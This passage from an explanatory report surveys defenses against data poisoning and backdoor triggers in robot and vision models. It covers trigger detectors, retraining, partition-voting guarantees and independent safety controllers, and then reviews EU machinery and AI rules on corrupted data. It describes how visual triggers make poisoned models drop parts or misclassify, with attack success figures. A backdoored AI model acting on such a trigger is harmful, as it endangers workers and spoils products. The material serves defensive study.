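The alarm may still come too late to prevent harm. In the gripper attack on unfamiliar tasks, it came an average of 5.7 planning steps after the trigger appeared, and the robot might have dropped the part by then.

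On a real WidowX arm running π0.5, the detector caught every box attack on two unfamiliar tasks and raised no false alarms. A simpler anomaly detector that examined only the robot's state did equally well, so this test doesn't show that the more complicated method is necessary. The experiments didn't include a trigger word on its own or an unusual starting position.

Engineers can try to remove a backdoor by retraining the model. *TMT* retrained poisoned models to move the same way with the trigger as without it, which raised success on the original tasks with the trigger present from at most 0.4% to between 92.2% and 95.5%. The retraining used matched recordings with and without the trigger, so a factory could apply it only after identifying the trigger.

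*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by masking suspicious parts of each image and reconstructing the scene without the trigger. The method works only if the trigger is visible in the image.

### Voting by models trained on separate data

The measures the NSA suggests against poisoning include adding clean data to outnumber the false examples. This can help if the false data contradicts the clean data. It is less useful against a backdoor like the blue sticker on the tray, because clean recordings seldom contain the trigger.

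The NSA also suggests combining several models, because false data may affect only some of them. If all the models learn from the same dataset, however, they can all learn the same backdoor. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, avoid this by giving each training example to only one model:

1. A hash of each example determines which group it belongs to.
2. A separate model learns from each group.
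3. All the models classify a new image, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Adding one false example can change at most one model and therefore one vote. If the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, changing m votes can't reverse the result as long as

$$a - m > b + m$$

Suppose 50 models vote 39 to 11 that a part is defective. Changing 13 votes gives 26 to 24, so the part still fails inspection. A 14th change would produce a tie. Each added example affects only one model, so the guarantee covers 13 added examples, whatever they contain. It covers only six altered examples, because altering one can change its hash and move it to another group, which affects two models.

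The main drawback is that each model learns from less data. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, 50 models classified 70.2% of test images correctly. For half of the test images, the answer was correct and guaranteed not to change if up to nine training examples were added or removed. With 250 models, each learned from only about 200 images. Accuracy fell to 55.7%, and the guarantee dropped to five examples.

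Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested an aggregation defense on 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They used smaller networks as the number of models grew, which shortened training but not prediction. The trigger for their backdoor was a 16-by-16-pixel black square.

| Number of models | Accuracy | Training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Backdoor success, 32 false images | Backdoor success, 384 false images |
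|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 5.3 hours | 14.8 seconds | 70.3% | 98.3% |
| 3 | 35.9% | 3.7 hours | 28.9 seconds | 54.2% | 97.6% |
| 16 | 18.3% | 2.9 hours | 119.4 seconds | 22.5% | 97.3% |

Sixteen models gave substantial protection against 32 false images but almost none against 384. They protected much better against a one-pixel trigger, which is harder to learn. With 1,281 false images, the attack's success rate fell from 67.4% for one model to 0.35% for 16. The loss of accuracy might be smaller in a factory that has to distinguish only a few kinds of defect.

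Voting reduces accuracy less when only the labels are in doubt, because each model can learn general features from all the images and use only its own group's labels. Levine and Feizi used this method to train 1,000 models, which reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by voting. For half of the test images, the vote would stay correct even if 392 training labels, or 0.8% of the total, were false. That is far below the 12% of false labels in the steel experiment.

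The basic guarantee assumes that one false label is enough to corrupt a model. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many false labels each model can withstand. On CIFAR-10, they could guarantee results against up to 26.5% more false labels with ten groups than with 1,000. Their main results apply to a mathematical idealisation of very wide neural networks, so a factory's ordinary network would need a different calculation.

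Voting can also work against attacks that its guarantee does not cover. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports tests in which manipulated examples made up 10% of a language model's preference data, which shows the model which answers people prefer. A single model produced the attacker's content in 9% to 47% of cases, depending on the topic and settings, compared with 0% to 3% for a vote of 20 models. Voting might help protect a language model that plans a robot's tasks, although the experiment did not involve robots.

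### Applying the vote to robot movements

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to models that choose actions. Each recorded sequence of actions goes to only one model, so a false demonstration can corrupt only one vote. If Bühler and Schutera's 320 episodes were split among seven models, the vote could withstand three false episodes as long as the other four models always agreed. But each model would learn from only about 46 episodes, and the original model succeeded only half the time after learning from all 320.

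Robot movements also rarely match exactly. Four models might turn a joint to 39.8, 40.0, 40.1 and 40.3 degrees, so no answer would have a majority. COPA works only with a fixed list of actions and in settings where the same action always has the same result, as Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

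*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the models' outputs for continuous movements using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the outputs. If four models output 40 degrees and a poisoned one outputs 90, the average is 50 but the geometric median is 40. The method can fail when there are several good ways to do a task. If half of the models steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a point between the two can have the same total distance as either side, so the method could select a path into the obstacle.

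Liu and colleagues add noise during training to limit how much any one example can influence the model. They report guarantees that the model would keep at least half its normal performance with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% in earlier work. Half the normal performance would be unacceptable on most production lines.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

A speed limit in a separate safety controller still works even if the learned model is poisoned, as long as neither the model nor its training data can change the limit. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies call for human oversight and failsafe practices when AI is used with industrial equipment.

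Limits built into training give weaker protection than a safety controller. Kuckhoff recommends in Control Design that developers put non-negotiable safety standards into the reward function, which scores a model's behaviour during training. This encourages the model to behave safely, but bad data or unfamiliar conditions could still lead it to exceed the limits, whereas a safety controller would stop the arm in either case.

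Suppose a safety controller in the 2022 cell, which used speed and separation monitoring, halved the robot's maximum speed from 500 to 250 mm per second. With the same reaction and stopping times, the arm would travel about 57 mm before stopping instead of 114. Its kinetic energy in a collision would fall by three quarters, because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed. The required distance from a person would fall only from 799 to 742 mm, since most of that distance allows for the person's movement.

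A space limit keeps the arm out of areas where people stand, and a force limit stops it when it presses too hard. These limits don't detect whether the robot is doing the right job. An arm that freezes or misplaces a weld may stay within all of them. The robot that cut an artificial hand with a toy knife could have done so slowly and within its permitted workspace. A sharp tool can also injure someone with a force that would be harmless from a blunt gripper.

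The safety controller also needs trustworthy measurements. If it uses the same joint readings as the robot controller, an intruder who falsifies them could make a fast movement appear slow. A separate sensor with its own wiring makes this harder.

Separate sensors can also reveal small errors in the product. Suppose a robot's joint readings and an independent camera each locate a drilled hole with a random error of 0.1 mm. The difference between the two measurements has a typical error of about 0.14 mm, so an alarm limit of 0.42 mm would rarely cause false alarms. An attacker who shifted every hole by 0.2 mm would usually stay below that limit. But averaged over 100 holes, the difference has a typical error of only 0.014 mm, so the shift would be obvious. If the attacker shifted only one hole in 50, the average would change by just 0.004 mm, and this check would miss it.

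The table compares these measures for the four kinds of failure, along with tests under changed conditions, such as different lighting or work clothes.

| Measure | Data poisoning | Dataset bias | False data injection | Data loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes, signatures and logs | Reveal changes made after signing | Record how data was collected but don't correct it | Reveal changes to readings signed at the sensor | Reveal deleted entries but not records that were never made |
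| Audits | Find many false records more easily than a few | Can reveal missing groups or conditions | Need separate evidence if the false readings look normal | Can find gaps by comparing records with a separate count |
| Filters and backdoor detectors | Catch some attacks, depending on the trigger | May mistake rare but genuine data for errors | Miss false readings that match normal operation | Can flag frozen or implausible readings |
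| Partition voting | Limits the effect of a few false examples | Doesn't help if every group has the same bias | Doesn't protect live readings | Doesn't replace missing data |
| Independent speed, force and space limits | Reduce the danger to people but allow bad parts | Reduce the danger if the model fails in new conditions | Work if the attacker can't falsify their sensors | Can stop the robot if lost safety data triggers a stop |
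| Separate sensors | Can reveal wrong movements or bad parts | Help if they don't share the model's weakness | Reveal contradictions unless the attacker falsifies both | Can reveal a failed sensor and sometimes replace it |
| Tests under changed conditions | Find a backdoor only if they include its trigger | Show which people, parts or conditions cause errors | Can include deliberately falsified readings | Can include disconnected or delayed sensors |

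## European rules on corrupted data in machinery

The European Union will soon require some protection against corrupted data in machinery, whereas the NSA's guidance on AI data security is voluntary. From 20 January 2027, anyone who puts a new machine on the European market must comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006.

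Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, which can be a factory that builds a robot cell for its own use. Dealers can keep selling machines that first reached the market under the old directive, and most robots now in factories won't have to meet the new requirements unless someone substantially modifies the robot.

The law's main purpose is to keep machines from injuring people. An intruder who shifts every drilled hole by 0.2 mm spoils the product, but the duties described below apply only if the change also makes the machine dangerous.

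### Protection against accidents and attacks

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements. Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", covers both accidental and intentional corruption. Manufacturers must:

- design the machine so that connecting another device to it, on site or remotely, doesn't create a hazard;
- identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements, and protect them adequately;
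- give the same protection to hardware that carries signals or data needed to connect to or access that software;
- make the machine show which software it needs to operate safely;
- make the machine collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.

The section doesn't define "adequately", prescribe a technique such as hashes or signatures, or mention training data. The training images for a safety model arguably count as critical data, since changing them changes the model. But the duty to collect evidence concerns the machine itself, so if a labelling contractor alters the images months before the machine exists, the machine's logs will contain no trace of the change.

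### Control systems and lost connections

Where the risks call for it, section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that would create a hazard. Hardware faults and errors in the control logic must not create a hazard either. It is unclear whether an employee or a contractor counts as a third party. Section 1.1.9 is not limited to third parties, so it may be more useful against insiders.

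The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions when it assesses the machine's risks. Neither operators nor the machine may later change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Machines whose behaviour evolves must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. A separate controller that limits speed and space could enforce some of these requirements.

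Section 1.2.6 covers lost data. A power or network connection that fails, fluctuates or comes back must not create a hazard, and protective devices must either remain fully effective or give a stop command. A robot that lost its camera connection and kept moving based on a worker's last known position would probably break this rule. If the camera stayed connected but kept sending the same image, the rule on hardware faults would apply instead.

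### Records and how long they last

| Record | How long it must be available |
|---|---|
| Log of interventions and of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload |
| Data on the safety decisions of self-evolving machines with software-based safety systems | One year after collection |
| Technical documentation, including the risk assessment | At least ten years after the machine reaches the market |

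If sensor data controls a machine's safety-related operations, the technical documentation must, where appropriate, describe the data and the development, testing and validation processes. This requirement does not oblige the manufacturer to keep the dataset. An investigator might therefore learn how the manufacturer collected its training images but have no earlier copy to compare with the poisoned set.

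The first two records serve only to show national authorities, when they make a reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements. These provisions give an injured worker no right to see them. A one-year retention period may also be too short for investigating a backdoor with a rare trigger. If the backdoor caused a near miss 14 months before anyone suspected sabotage, the record of the model's decision could already have been deleted.

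### Who assesses a learned safety component

Manufacturers can assess many types of machine themselves, but the Machinery Regulation requires them to involve a notified body for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A notified body is an independent organisation that national authorities have approved. It can examine the design, assess the manufacturer's whole quality system or check an individual machine.

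The same rule covers a learned safety system built into a machine, but the notified body has to assess only that system. The rule would not apply to a VLA that moves the arm if a conventional controller performed all the safety functions.

The law doesn't define "self-evolving". A person detector that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies, but one trained once and then frozen might not. The frozen detector would still be a protective device for detecting people. A manufacturer may assess such a device itself only by following official standards or specifications that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Kurzidem and colleagues found no suitable standard, so unless one has appeared since, the manufacturer of a frozen detector would probably need a notified body too.

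A factory that retrains the detector on its own images could take on the manufacturer's duties, but only if the retraining counts as a substantial modification. The manufacturer must not have planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require certain extra protection, such as a new guard that cannot be added without changing the safety control system. Retraining that makes the detector miss more people increases the risk, but it might not meet the last condition if the factory could solve the problem by restoring the old model.

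### The standards behind the law

If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, a European standard that the Commission has officially listed, its machine is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, is preparing EN 50742 for protection against corruption. *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, a page by the compliance software company IBF Solutions last updated on 5 October 2026, reports that the final draft was in the formal vote and still unpublished. Once published, the standard will give a presumption of conformity only after the Commission lists it.

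According to IBF Solutions, the draft has manufacturers identify the software, communications and interfaces that safety depends on. They then choose a security level by comparing a likely attacker's abilities with the effort an attack would take, and by considering how badly someone could be hurt. The levels run from 0, for completely isolated networks, to 3, where an attack is highly probable. If the safety control system detects manipulated data, the machine must enter a safe state. Other people must be able to read the logs, and physical evidence such as a broken seal can replace digital logging where it isn't practical.

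DIN, the German standards body, describes the standard's scope as hardware, software and data that could influence a machine's safety. Genorma's *prEN 50742*, an early project description, ties the standard to section 1.1.9 and the parts of section 1.2.1 on attacks and logging, and excludes the safety of control systems as such. A manufacturer could therefore follow the standard closely and protect a detector well against tampering, even though the detector is biased.

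Industrial robots also have their own safety standard, ISO 10218, whose 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts of this edition in September 2026, but under the old directive. It also repeals the whole list from 20 January 2027, so the standard can give a presumption of conformity under the new law only if it is listed again.

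### Training data under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places more specific duties on data on the providers of high-risk AI systems. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must look for biases that could affect people's health and safety, take steps to prevent or reduce them, and identify gaps in the data. The data must also suit the setting where the system will work. For a detector on a factory ceiling, suitable data would include overhead views, protective suits and people crouching behind machines.

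Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and explicitly mentions data poisoning. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data, pretrained components and inputs to the finished model. If a system keeps learning after sale, they must also limit the risk that its biased outputs become its future training data.

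Neither article sets a maximum false negative rate or a share of poisoned data that a model must withstand. Technical standards would have to supply such figures.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act originally applied these duties directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they no longer apply directly. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the act.

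The adopted text moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a few of the act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Articles 10 and 15 are not among them.

The Commission must add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are measures it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on data and poisoning. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

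The delegated acts have to apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend this by another two, so the Commission would need to adopt the acts by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline.

The change did not remove any duties that manufacturers were already carrying out, because the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products were not due to apply until August 2027. The Omnibus postponed them to August 2028 for both machinery and Section A products. Machinery will face weaker requirements than Section A products only if the Commission misses the deadline or carries the requirements over incompletely. Toy and lift manufacturers could then have to meet Article 10 while robot manufacturers had no equivalent duty.

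### One set of rules or two

The argument for a single set of rules is that robot manufacturers shouldn't have to prove the same thing twice. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that, in principle, manufacturers no longer need separate assessments of the AI safety component under the AI Act and of the complete machine. Parts of the machinery industry had lobbied for simpler compliance, and lawmakers accepted the argument about duplication. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), lists "No overlapping rules for machinery product safety" among the main results.

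Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the European Trade Union Confederation's objections in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work. The Omnibus's preamble supports this by listing three provisions that let manufacturers combine AI checks with their existing risk and quality procedures. A single law for machinery may still be easier for a small company to follow, but it was not the only way to prevent double assessment.

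Their second objection is that, even before the delegated acts, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that high-risk AI in a machine is safe. Ståhl and Romani reply that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create a protection that the law lacks. This is a real weakness for biased data, because a manufacturer may choose to follow a standard on representative datasets, but Annex III does not yet require representative data.

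They also warn against narrowing the term "safety component" any further. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This includes a person detector that stops a robot. The preamble excludes quality control unrelated to safety, so a steel inspection model would usually fall outside the definition.

### Applying the rules to a cobot

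Suppose a manufacturer sells a cobot in March 2027. Its machine-learned person detector slows the arm when someone approaches. The manufacturer trained the detector once and then froze it.

| Problem | Main rule that applies | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the detector's model file | Sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 | How much protection is adequate |
| A contractor poisons the training images before sale | Section 1.1.9, if the images count as critical data | The cobot's logs can't reveal it |
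| The training images show too few crouching workers | General duty to assess and reduce risks | No explicit requirement for representative data |
| The camera loses its connection | Section 1.2.6 | How quickly the cobot must react |

The rules are clearest about tampering after sale. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, adds to them. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Manufacturers must now report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of the act's other duties start in December 2027. The Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first supporting standard to 18 November. Because the act isn't limited to physical danger, it could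 also cover a weakness that lets an intruder misplace drilled holes.

The law covers bias less directly. The manufacturer must consider foreseeable conditions of use, such as a maintenance worker crouching beside the cobot. If the detector regularly missed such workers, an authority could find the cobot unsafe without examining the training data. But the law doesn't explicitly require the manufacturer to check the dataset for missing groups before sale. A manufacturer could describe its data accurately, report a high average detection rate, and never discover that the detector often misses maintenance staff.

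The delegated acts should close this gap, but perhaps not for every detector. Under the AI Act's 2024 text, a safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs an independent assessment. If new standards were to let a manufacturer assess its frozen detector without an independent body, the AI requirements might not apply to the detector. The meaning of "self-evolving" could therefore determine both which data rules apply and who checks the cobot.

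The transfer may also make it harder to test for bias using sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health. The Omnibus gives AI providers a legal basis for processing such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Read literally, the new rules exclude high-risk AI in machinery from this provision, because the provision isn't among the few that still apply to Section B products. A cobot manufacturer could still recruit people who consent to the use of their data, as the FHIBE benchmark did.
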